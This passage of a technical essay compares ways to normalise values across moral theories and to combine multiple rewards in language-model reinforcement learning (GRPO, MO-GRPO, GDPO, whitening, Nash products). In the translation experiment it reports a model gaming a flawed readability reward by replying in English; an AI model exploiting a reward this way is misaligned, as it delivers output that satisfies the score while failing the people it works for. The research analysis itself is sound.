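If A can be done in three ways, say by signing a form in blue, black or green ink, the six options become eight. The standard deviation of welfare rises from 2 to 2.45 and that of duty falls from 0.5 to 0.48, so a duty point becomes worth 5.06 welfare points instead of 4. That is just enough to make C beat A, even though nobody's moral views have changed and the colour of the ink doesn't matter on either theory.

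MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that the options need a measure, which gives each one a share of the total space of possibilities. If A had a share of one sixth before it was split by ink colour, each of the three versions gets one eighteenth, and the variances return to their original values. A measure also lets the method handle infinitely many options. But someone has to supply the measure, and different measures give different exchange rates.

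There is a related dispute about how many decisions to look at. A narrow method, like Lockhart's, rescales the theories afresh in each decision. A broad method fixes the scale once, over all the decisions a person might face. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer the broad kind, partly because every narrow method can go round in circles. They use three theories:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
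|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, any narrow method gives each theory's preferred option the same lead, so the option with more credence behind it wins. B beats A with 70% of the credence, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%. Majority voting produces this kind of cycle, and it occurs here even though the theories have cardinal values.

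Narrow methods also erase the difference between big and small decisions. Whether to tell a white lie may be trivial for a utilitarian and serious for a follower of Kant. Rescaling within that one decision enlarges the utilitarian difference until it matches the Kantian one, while a broad method can leave it small.

The drawback of a broad method is that hardly anyone could apply it, because you would need to know roughly where an act falls among all the acts you might ever choose from, and how likely each was to come up. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest using your "fundamental prior", the probabilities you would start from before any evidence, so that the exchange rate doesn't change as you learn. They accept that this is hard to use, but say they are describing what makes a choice correct, which needn't be a procedure anyone can follow. That is a fair defence of a philosophical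 theory, but it offers little help to someone who has to choose.

### A search with no clear winner

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong describes working with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill to find a principled normalization, and writes that "in a certain sense, this work failed". They learned a lot about how the rules behave, but no rule was better than the others in every way. Armstrong looks at rules that rescale each theory on its own, so he sets aside bargaining rules, which rescale each theory in light of all the others.

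To his surprise, equal range did best on the formal tests, although he calls it the "dumbest" of the rules. Adding a copy of an existing option never changes the best or worst value, so equal range needs no measure to handle copies. When the options have equal weights, adding a copy can change the result of any of the other rules. Equal range also passes a test about irrelevant information, which equal variance fails.

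Suppose a coin flip will decide whether you face a choice about animals or a choice about promises. One theory concerns only animals, the other only promises, and their values have the same variance. Now suppose a request to break a promise might come in blue or black ink, with equal chances, and you may plan a different response for each colour. If every plan has equal weight, the variance of the promises theory halves, because many of the new plans combine good and bad responses that partly cancel. The variance of the animals theory stays the same. Equalising the variances again makes promises count about 1.4 times as much as before, because of a detail that is irrelevant on both theories. Armstrong considers this a big worry, since the world is full of such details.

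He still doesn't adopt equal range, because he can't see why the worst possible outcome should help set the scale. He most likes the distance from mean to maximum, since it measures how much an agent can achieve by choosing well instead of at random, though this rule fails the mirror-image test. He also says he doesn't fully grasp what variance normalization means. One commenter pointed out that you can estimate variance from a sample of options, whereas finding the best and worst may mean going through them all.

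### When little is at stake

Giving theories an equal say also looks like the wrong goal if more really is at stake on some theories than on others. A theory can hardly be treated unfairly in the way a person can. If an act matters only slightly on a theory, that is part of the theory, and rescaling misrepresents it.

Riedener (2021) gives a good example in *Uncertain Values*. Suppose you are certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does too. You are then unsure between a theory that values only pleasure and one that values both. It is sensible to assume that pleasure is worth the same on both theories, because you have no doubts about pleasure. But the theory with two values usually has more variance. If pleasure and beauty vary independently and by equal amounts, it has twice as much, and equalising the variances cuts the worth of pleasure on that theory by about 30%, so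 you would have to believe that pleasure matters less if beauty matters too.

*Moral Uncertainty* avoids this case by restricting the method to incomparable theories. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake on one theory than on another, rescaling can't get it wrong. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave open whether equal say tells us anything about how theories really compare, and mention that they disagree about this among themselves.

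The restriction answers the beauty example, but Riedener finds it ad hoc to fall back on a "convenient normalisation principle" wherever there are no real comparisons. If two theories can't be compared, perhaps there is often no right answer about what to do when you are torn between them, and a formula that always produces one obscures that.

### Worse by every theory

The most damaging objection does not depend on comparing theories. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises it partly against a view he once defended, that you should follow the theory you find most probable. It also applies to normalization within a single decision.

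You start with 50% credence in each of two theories. A new argument will soon raise your credence in one of them to 60%, but you don't know which. If it supports the first theory, you will face decision $a$, and if it supports the second, decision $b$. In either decision, you can go up or down.

| Decision | Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Up | 5 | 1 |
| $a$ | Down | 4 | 4 |
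| $b$ | Up | 1 | 5 |
| $b$ | Down | 4 | 4 |

With two options, equalizing either the range or the variance gives each theory's preferred option the same lead over the other, so the more probable theory determines the choice. You go up in both $a$, where theory 1 has 60% probability, and $b$, where theory 2 has 60%.

If theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance in advance that the new argument will support it and lead you to $a$. Going up both times is then worth $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$ on average, while going down both times is worth 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if theory 2 is true. You could therefore have known from the start that the plan you followed is worse on both theories.

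The stakes depend on which argument appears, which may seem odd. Gustafsson gives a longer version in which a separate random event sets the stakes, and the plan that normalization recommends is still worse on both theories, by 5.3 to 6.

Any fixed exchange rate between the theories, even an arbitrary one, prevents this. Let one point on theory 2 be worth $k$ points on theory 1. Going up in $a$ gains one point on theory 1 and loses three on theory 2, so it is better only if $0.6 > 0.4 \times 3k$, which means $k < 0.5$. Going up in $b$ is better only if $k > 2$. No single rate makes going up better in both decisions. Normalizing within each decision wrongly favors going up in both because it uses one rate in $a$ and another in $b$.

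You could instead normalize over complete plans at the start and then stick to the chosen plan. Gustafsson objects that your choice in $a$ would then depend on options in $b$ that you can no longer reach, and that nothing justifies giving the starting point this special role.

The broad version of equal variance keeps one exchange rate throughout, so it avoids the trap. Gustafsson objects to its measure. He considers it an ad hoc addition and finds it implausible that what you should do today depends on probabilities you started from long ago. These objections are much weaker than the one against the narrow version. He concludes that maximising expected value with arbitrary but constant exchange rates might be the best approach available, unless rationality requires being certain of one moral theory.

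### Building the comparison instead

Several philosophers would rather base the exchange rate between theories on the theories' content. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, compares theories that share strong enough principles, such as two that agree about pleasure but differ over beauty. This gives sensible answers where it applies, but many pairs of theories have little in common.

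Riedener wants to make more theories comparable, starting from judgments people already make under uncertainty. Suppose you give 99% credence to a theory on which all suffering counts and 1% to a theory on which only human suffering counts, and you can spare a million animals a life of torture by giving one person a hangnail. The theories disagree, but sparing the animals is clearly the better choice, so some comparison between them must hold. Riedener looks for the right comparison using general rules for reasonable belief: preferring simple assumptions, changing one's mind no more than the evidence demands, and keeping one's beliefs coherent. For example, someone who has always valued pleasure and now wonders whether beauty matters too has no reason to revise the value of pleasure, so it stays the same on both theories. For theories that differ more, the rules may give only a rough exchange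 rate, which can vary with what each person believed before.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr has suggested spreading your credence directly over possible values for the options in front of you, so that there are no theories to compare. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, thinks this can work, but not merely because it avoids theories. Suppose you are unsure whether eating fish is permissible because you can't decide between two philosophers, W. D. Ross and Peter Singer, and each has left you a list of values. You have no reason to think the two lists use the same unit, whether or not you call them theories.

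The case is easier if both lists are your own. Aboodi imagines Inti, who is tempted to eat a fish but has conflicting intuitions about animals. If animal suffering is negligible, she rates eating the fish at 1 and going without it at −1. If it matters as much as human suffering, eating the fish drops to −6. Going without it stays at −1 because her disappointment is just as bad either way, which gives the two lists a common unit. If she gives the two possibilities equal credence, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and going without it has −1, so she should go without it.

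## Standardising each reward and then adding

In language model training, giving the rewards equal variance has also become a common alternative to the usual practice of adding the raw rewards. For each prompt, the developer subtracts each reward's mean over the sampled responses, divides by its standard deviation, and then adds the rewards together. This is meant to keep any reward from dominating just because its numbers are larger. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, train image generators this way, so that each reward contributes "an advantage of unit scale by construction". *MO-GRPO* adds that developers can use off-the-shelf reward models without tuning their scales by hand.

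### Why a plain sum favours the reward that varies most

Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards first and standardises the total. Let $R = r_1 + \cdots + r_n$ be the total and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of reward $r_i$. *MO-GRPO* measures a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage $A$. Since $A$ is just $R$ shifted and rescaled, this is the correlation between $r_i$ and $R$:

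$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, R)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma} = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

If the rewards are uncorrelated, the covariances vanish and the influence is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, so it is proportional to the reward's standard deviation. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is 0.20 and the second's is 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training.

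Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*. They write each reward as $r_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i z_i$, where $\mu_i$ is its mean, $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation and $z_i$ its z-score. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the means and leaves a sum of z-scores, each weighted by its reward's standard deviation.

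MO-GRPO divides before adding:

$$A^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Each standardised reward has a standard deviation of 1. If the $n$ rewards are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, and each reward's correlation with the sum is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.71 for two rewards.

Shifting or rescaling any of the rewards doesn't change the sum of the standardised rewards, just as it doesn't change the advantage when GRPO has only one reward. Replacing $r_i$ with $a r_i + b$, where $a$ is positive, multiplies both $r_i - \mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ by $a$, so their ratio stays the same.

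Standardising removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt and the factor that reflects the labellers' consistency, neither of which preference data can settle. In the wasps' nest example, tripling the consistency of the harmlessness labellers would not change any advantage. The exchange rate now depends on how widely the sampled responses differ on each criterion.

Two rewards with equal influence can also cancel out. The three responses from earlier have helpfulness rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and harmlessness rewards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Standardised, these become −1, 0 and 1 for helpfulness and 1, 0 and −1 for harmlessness, so all three totals are zero, even if the harmlessness rewards are first multiplied by 100. A plain sum would give one response the highest total only because of the rewards' arbitrary scales, whereas the standardised sum gives the training algorithm no reason to favour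 any of the three.

### The translation experiment

*MO-GRPO* tests the method on English-to-Japanese translation with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. In the tests on Llama, a model with 3 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini played no part in the training.

| Llama model | Accuracy | Readability | Wins against the untrained model |
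|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability a lot, partly because the model stopped writing Japanese. When asked to translate a sentence about how technology has changed our lives, the model replied in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. On the test passages, the standard deviation of Llama's readability scores was roughly three times that of its accuracy scores, so a plain sum gave more weight to readability from the start.

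The same thing happened in Chinese. The untrained Llama answered in another language 14.7% of the time, GRPO raised this to 68.7%, and MO-GRPO cut it to 5.6%. But the readability score was badly designed, since it rewarded text in the wrong language. With a large penalty for answers that weren't in Chinese, GRPO's rate fell to 1.2%, and the model trained with it won 71.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO. A larger Qwen model, trained on Japanese with plain GRPO, gained some readability without losing accuracy. Standardising seems to help most when one of the rewards is easy to exploit.

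The scale can also be fixed in advance. In another test, the researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, instead of from each group of responses. This also prevented the exploitation, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that the scale matters only in being reasonable, though they warn that fixed values may suit some kinds of text badly.

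A further experiment combined a learned reward model for general quality with a reward for staying close to a reference length. The two conflict because the reward model tends to prefer long answers. Plain GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42, much as in the example of the three responses whose totals were all zero. *MO-GRPO* presents this as the best outcome when both rewards matter, but a developer willing to accept somewhat longer answers in exchange for better ones would disagree.

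### GDPO

NVIDIA's GDPO uses nearly the same formula, but Liu and colleagues started from a different problem. They noticed that GRPO gives the same advantages to groups of responses that earned quite different rewards.

Suppose the model writes two responses to a prompt, and each response is scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. In one case, the first response scores 0 on both rewards and the second scores 1 on only one of them, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another case, the second response scores 1 on both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which is twice as large in the second case, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, and training reinforces the better response equally whether it scored 1 on one reward or on both.

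GDPO works in three steps.

1. It standardises each reward separately within the group.
2. It adds the standardised rewards, with weights if the developer wants them.
3. It standardises the sums again over the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

The second step gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case, because only one reward differs between the responses, and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, because both do.

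With equal weights, neither GRPO nor GDPO gets a learning signal when three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, although Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO does better in this case. GRPO gets no signal because all three totals are 1, and GDPO gets none because the standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added.

They then trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using the format and correctness rewards described earlier. These are the averages of five runs for the model with 1.5 billion parameters:

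| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO scored a few points higher on both measures. With 3 billion parameters the gap was smaller, with GDPO at 40.9% against 39.2% for accuracy and 82.2% against 81.6% for format.

The 0% comes from a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean of the total reward but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. It learned to choose tools about as well as ordinary GRPO did, but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The rewards' different scales may also have contributed. When the responses in a group are equally correct and differ only in format, ordinary GRPO scales up the small format difference to a standard deviation of one. Without the division,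 that difference stays small compared with the correctness differences in other groups, which can be up to six times as large.

The maths results are similar. Each answer scored 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On AIME, a hard competition for school students, a small DeepSeek model reached 29.4% accuracy when trained with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and 6.5% of its answers exceeded the limit with GDPO, compared with 10.8% with GRPO. On some easier tests with larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate. On programming tasks with three rewards, models trained with the two methods solved about the same number of problems, but those trained with GDPO wrote code with fewer bugs and exceeded the limit less often.

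Most of these rewards are rules with known ranges. Ban and colleagues come closer to the problem of arbitrary scales by combining a Bradley-Terry reward model for how attractive an image is with a checklist of whether it follows the prompt. Training on attractiveness alone reduced prompt-following by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone reduced attractiveness by 2.5%. Training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5% and attractiveness by 3.5%. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses separate standardisation to train a language model, which writes many words at once, to be both fast and accurate. Without it, training was noisier and slower and peaked at a lower reward.

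### Equal spread is a choice about values

Standardising gives every reward the same spread, which is a decision about how much each should count, although developers often describe it as a way to avoid tuning. Philosophers defend equal variance as a way to give equal influence to theories that someone finds equally probable. A developer has no similar reason to give safety and style equal influence, and *MO-GRPO* acknowledges that equal weights are a problem when some objectives matter more than others or some reward models are more reliable.

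Dividing by the standard deviation makes each point of harmlessness count for little when a language model's responses to a prompt vary widely in harmlessness, and for a lot when they are almost always safe. A developer might well want harmlessness to count for more when the model is erratic about safety.

Each reward also has less influence as more are added. With five uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, with the advantage, so correctness counts no more than a minor check on style. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, reports that GDPO with five rewards failed in this way and that three modified versions did no better. One of those runs ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the method, but the author concludes that secondary rewards should count only once an answer is correct.

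In *DVAO*, from Alibaba, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on maths, with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and length. Adding the raw rewards gave 39.0% accuracy. GDPO kept nearly all answers within the length limit, but its accuracy was 13.4%, worse than the untrained model's 25.8%. Standardising each reward and adding, without GDPO's final step over the batch, gave 38.8%. The collapse therefore seems to come from the batch step, or from how they implemented it, and not from equal spread letting the easy length goal crowd out accuracy. However, Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without the batch step, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

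Jiang and colleagues propose giving more weight to rewards that vary more, on the view that a reward with little variation is mostly noise. Their method reached 42.2% accuracy with 99.9% of answers within the limit. It multiplies each standardised reward by its own standard deviation, and this undoes the standardising:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\sigma_i \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} = \sum_i w_i\,(r_i - \mu_i)$$

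Within a group, the method therefore ranks the responses as a plain weighted sum would, and only the size of the update differs. That may be fine when all the rewards run from 0 to 1, as they do in the paper. With two learned reward models, the trade-off between them would again depend on their arbitrary scales.

### Correlated rewards count more than once

Suppose a developer adds one standardised reward for accuracy and two for style, and the two style rewards always agree. Each reward has a standard deviation of 1, but style counts twice in the total. If accuracy and style are uncorrelated, the total has a correlation of 0.89 with style and 0.45 with accuracy. Real rewards rarely agree perfectly, but any positive correlation between the style rewards gives style some of this extra weight.

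*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (WAS-PO) tries to correct for this by multiplying the standardised rewards by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the rewards' correlation matrix. This operation, called whitening, produces uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to its corresponding reward. WAS-PO then applies the developer's weights to the components.

For two rewards, whitening works on their sum and their difference. When the rewards have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the sum is proportional to $1+\rho$ and that of the difference to $1-\rho$. Whitening divides each by the square root of its variance, so when the rewards nearly always agree, it greatly enlarges the few cases in which they differ. If the developer's weights are $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the larger, the second reward ends up with the weight

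$$v_2 = \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the second term grows without limit. The weight turns negative when $\rho$ exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, and training then pushes the second reward down.

This happened in an experiment on school maths problems. A correct answer earned one reward, with weight 1, and a correct answer in the requested format earned a second, with weight 0.3. The second reward's effective weight turns negative when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. Early in training the correlation was about 0.98, which made the effective weights 2.94 and −2.01, so correct answers in the wrong format received the largest advantages. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, whereas both rose under GDPO.

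On tool calling with three rewards, WAS-PO's average training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's, and was higher in all seven runs. On new prompts, its accuracy was no better than GDPO's (0.438 against 0.446), and with four rewards it was about 0.03 lower. WAS-PO also standardises over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, so the gain in training may not come from whitening.

Bai and colleagues used an earlier form of whitening to train LongCat-Flash, a large model from the Chinese company Meituan. They also replaced z-scores with a measure based partly on rank, because a few responses can dominate a z-score. If one response in 16 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its z-score is 3.75 and theirs are −0.25. On a smaller model, the combination scored 83.6% on an instruction-following test, against 78.6% for GDPO, but did slightly worse on creative writing. On LongCat-Flash,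 they compared it only with GRPO. It clearly beat GRPO on writing, but results on reasoning and code were mixed.

Correlation between rewards may not need correcting. Two rewards may measure different qualities that usually occur together, such as the clarity and completeness of an explanation, and a developer may want to reward both in full. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* acknowledges that whether to correct it depends on what the weights are supposed to mean. It recommends merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened, which seems much safer than an automatic correction that can reverse a goal.

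### Small differences become large ones

Suppose four answers to a question about soup score 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 for harmlessness, and four answers to a question about poison score 3, 0, 0 and −3. Standardising within each prompt turns both sets into 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. A difference of 0.01 between the soup answers, which is probably an error in the reward model, then gets the same weight as a serious difference between the poison answers.

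*RAGEN-2* (2026) shows how this harms training even with one reward. If the random error in the training signal stays the same, halving the reward's variance on a prompt doubles the minimum squared error in the update from that prompt. Using several rewards makes this more likely, because any one of them may barely vary while the others vary a lot. In the tool-calling experiments with WAS-PO, for instance, answers that passed the accuracy check had length rewards between 0.61 and about 0.76, and GDPO scaled even these small differences up to the same spread as large ones.

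Multiplying a reward by a small coefficient before standardising it does not reduce its influence. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that earn a bonus, multiplied by a coefficient, for predicting what they will see next. When the bonus accounts for nearly all the variation in a group's rewards, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the coefficient and the bonus has its full effect. If the developer standardises each reward separately, the coefficient cancels on every prompt where the bonus varies, regardless of the other rewards.

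A reward that is exactly the same for every response in a group contributes nothing in that group, so one that varies on only a few prompts can also have too little influence over the whole batch, as *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) points out.

### Setting the weights afterwards

Practitioners have a good reply to the complaint about values, which is that the developer can still multiply each reward by a weight after standardising it. GDPO allows this in its second step. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) divides its rewards by their standard deviations and then doubles the weight of the topic-coverage reward, a factor the researchers chose by testing summaries on separate data. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to speak, finds that dividing by the standard deviation gives more precise control over each reward's contribution.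 Without it, the reward with the larger spread had more influence than its weight alone would give it.

Standardised rewards can still be weighted before they are added, so the goals need not count equally. Standardising also gives the weights a definite meaning, which they lack in a sum of raw rewards. With a weight of 2 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness, a gain of one standard deviation in harmlessness adds as much to the total as a gain of two standard deviations in helpfulness.

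But the amount of harmlessness in one standard deviation varies between prompts. If the weight is 2 and harmlessness has a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on another, a point of harmlessness adds 4 to the total on the first prompt and 1 on the second. The standard deviation also changes as the model learns. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore still describes GDPO as "a form of implicit reward weighting". The developer chooses how to weigh a standard deviation of harmlessness against one of helpfulness, but the model's responses determine how large each standard deviation is.

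## Multiplying rewards instead of adding them

Multiplying the rewards also removes their scales, and doesn't require measuring how widely the model's responses vary. Doubling one reward doubles every product, so the policy with the largest product stays the same. But multiplication requires a zero point for each reward, and preference data don't supply one.

### Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash proposed multiplying in 1950, for two people who can both gain from a deal but disagree about which deal to make. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes such a problem by the combinations of utility the parties can reach and the fallback they get if they fail to agree.

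For language models, the rewards take the place of the people. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be the average of reward $i$ under policy $\pi$, and let $d_i$ be its value at the fallback. Among the policies that improve every reward on the fallback, Nash's rule selects the one with the largest product of gains:

$$\max_\pi \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(V_i(\pi) - d_i\big)$$

Nash derived the product from four conditions on a reasonable deal.

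1. No other available deal is better for one side and at least as good for the other.
2. Shifting or rescaling either side's utility doesn't change the deal.
3. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
4. Removing deals that the two wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.

Only maximizing the product meets all four conditions. To prove this, rescale the utilities so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a weighted coin toss between that deal and (1, 1), with a small enough chance of picking that deal, would give a product above 1. Now suppose every deal with gains adding up to 2 or less were available. That situation is symmetric, so the first and third conditions select (1, 1). By the fourth condition, (1, 1) remains the choice when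 we remove the added deals. Critics mostly object to the fourth condition. The best-known rival rule drops it and gives each side the same share of the most it could have gained.

The second condition is the one that matters for reward models, and it takes one line to check. If we replace each reward $r_i$ with $a_i r_i + b_i$, the fallback changes in the same way, so $b_i$ cancels:

$$\prod_i \big(a_i V_i + b_i - a_i d_i - b_i\big) = (a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n)\prod_i \big(V_i - d_i\big)$$

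The factor in front is the same for every policy, so the policies stay in the same order.

*Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) lists possible trades between two people, X and Y. The table gives five of them, with the sums and products before and after X's utility is multiplied by ten.

| Gain to X | Gain to Y | Sum | Product | Sum, X times ten | Product, X times ten |
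|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 21 | 21 | 42 | 441 | 231 | 4,410 |
| 27 | 17 | 44 | 459 | 287 | 4,590 |
| 34 | 9 | 43 | 306 | 349 | 3,060 |
| 39 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 390 | 0 |

Before the change of scale, the sum is highest for the trade that gives X 27 and Y 17. Afterwards, it is highest for the trade that gives Y nothing. The product is highest for the trade with 27 and 17 in both cases.

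Adding a constant to a reward model's scores doesn't change a response's gain over the fallback. The model scores a whole response once, so the constant cancels when the fallback's score is subtracted. The same paper argues that shifting a utility, unlike rescaling it, can change which trades people accept, but its argument adds the constant to every item traded, so the shift makes giving up three items for two less attractive.

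### Weights that adjust themselves

Maximising a product of positive numbers is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, which has a simple gradient:

$$\nabla \sum_i \log\big(V_i - d_i\big) = \sum_i \frac{1}{V_i - d_i}\,\nabla V_i$$

At each step, training therefore follows a weighted sum in which each reward's weight is one divided by its gain so far. If helpfulness has gained 4 points and harmlessness 1, the weights are 0.25 and 1, so one more point of harmlessness counts as much as four more points of helpfulness. Once harmlessness has also gained 4, a point of either counts equally. Multiplying the harmlessness reward by 100 makes its gain 100 times as large and its weight 1/100 as large, so training doesn't change.

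The gains here are averages over all prompts, so at any point in training the weights are the same for every prompt. A point of harmlessness counts as much in an answer about soup as in an answer about poison, which isn't true if the developer standardises the rewards separately for each prompt. The relative weights still change as the gains grow.

Taking the logarithm also keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference policy at the same relative strength when a reward is rescaled, because rescaling only adds a constant to the sum of logarithms. If the objective contained the raw product, rescaling would change the size of the product but not the penalty, and a developer would have to adjust $\beta$ to compensate.

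The rule compares proportional changes in the gains instead of using an exchange rate. A policy that cuts one gain by 10% has to raise another by more than 11% to score higher, and one that halves a gain has to more than double another. This is a value judgement too, and sometimes an odd one, because going from a gain of 0.01 to 0.02 counts for as much as going from 10 to 20, even if nobody could notice the first improvement.

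A developer who cares more about harmlessness can raise the harmlessness gain to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 2, a 1% increase in the harmlessness gain raises the product about as much as a 2% increase in the helpfulness gain. These exponents mean the same thing whatever the reward models' scales are, unlike the weights in a sum of raw rewards.

### Choosing the fallback

The result now depends on the fallback. Suppose a developer is choosing between a cautious policy, which averages 4 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness, and a forthright one, which averages 7 and 6.

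| Fallback | Helpfulness and harmlessness at the fallback | Product, cautious | Product, forthright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2 and 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Worst achievable scores | −10 and 0 | 14 × 8 = 112 | 17 × 6 = 102 |
| Refusing every request | 0 and 9 | harmlessness falls | harmlessness falls |

The forthright policy wins if we measure gains from the reference policy, and the cautious one wins if we measure them from the worst achievable scores. If we measure them from a policy that refuses everything, neither qualifies, because both are less harmless than refusing.

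The reference policy is probably the most natural fallback, since the rule then guarantees that training makes no reward worse on average. It also answers the same prompts, so each reward model's arbitrary per-prompt constant cancels. But all the gains are zero when training starts, which makes the weights infinite, so the developer has to set a minimum for the gains or begin with a different rule. Also, if the reference policy is already almost perfectly safe, harmlessness can gain very little, which gives it a very large weight.

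A refusal is a sensible zero point for helpfulness but an unworkable one for harmlessness, as the table shows. Using the worst achievable scores as zero points keeps every gain positive, but it has the same weakness as giving moral theories equal ranges. The helpfulness score of −10 might belong to a page of gibberish that no trained model would write, yet it still affects the choice between two reasonable policies.

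One shortcut is to add a constant large enough to make every score positive. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, where they learn a separate reward for each group of people and use the Nash product to choose one policy for everyone. In their opening example, half the people score options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half score them at 0, ½ and 1. The three options look equally good if we pool everyone's comparisons or add the two rewards. But the products are 0, ¼ and 0, so the product is highest for B, the compromise.

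Preference data can't determine the right constant, yet Zhong and colleagues point out that different constants can lead to different policies. For example, suppose two groups score one policy at 1 and 5 and another at 2.5 and 2.5. The products are 5 and 6.25, so the policy with equal scores ranks higher. Adding 10 to every score changes the products to 165 and 156.25, so the policy with unequal scores now ranks higher.

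As the constant $C$ grows, the Nash product turns back into a plain sum. For large $C$,

$$\log(C + V_i) \approx \log C + \frac{V_i}{C},$$

so every reward gets the same weight, $1/C$. The scale problem comes back too, because $C$ stays put when someone rescales one group's reward. Zhong and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's shortfall from the best possible Nash product shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons from each group, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough. The guarantee is for the product with their constant, though, and it can't tell a developer which constant to use.

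### Products of averages and averages of products

A policy can do well on average without ever doing well on both rewards at once. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that serves two users. One policy flips a coin to decide which user gets 1 and which gets 0. Another always gives each user slightly less than ½. The first policy has the larger product of averages, even though the product of the two rewards is zero every time it acts. A language model that gave reckless answers half the time and useless refusals the other half would also score well on the product of averages.

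Fan and colleagues therefore maximise the average of the $n$-th root of the product of the rewards. They like this rule partly because it doesn't require tuning the rewards' relative scales. The zero point isn't a problem in their setting either. In one of their examples, about a delivery company, a reward of zero means that a neighbourhood gets no deliveries.

Fan and colleagues prove that when rewards build up over many steps, it is intractable even to get arbitrarily close to the best policy for this objective, because the problem includes dividing indivisible goods fairly among people. The best policy for the product of averages is much easier to find in small problems. Their agent also has to track what each user has received, since a user who has received little should come first next time.

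A reward model that scores each finished response once avoids this difficulty, because the product is then just another score for the response. But the developer loses the ability to trade across prompts. If no response to a prompt can score above the fallback on harmlessness, none has a positive product, however much the responses differ in helpfulness.

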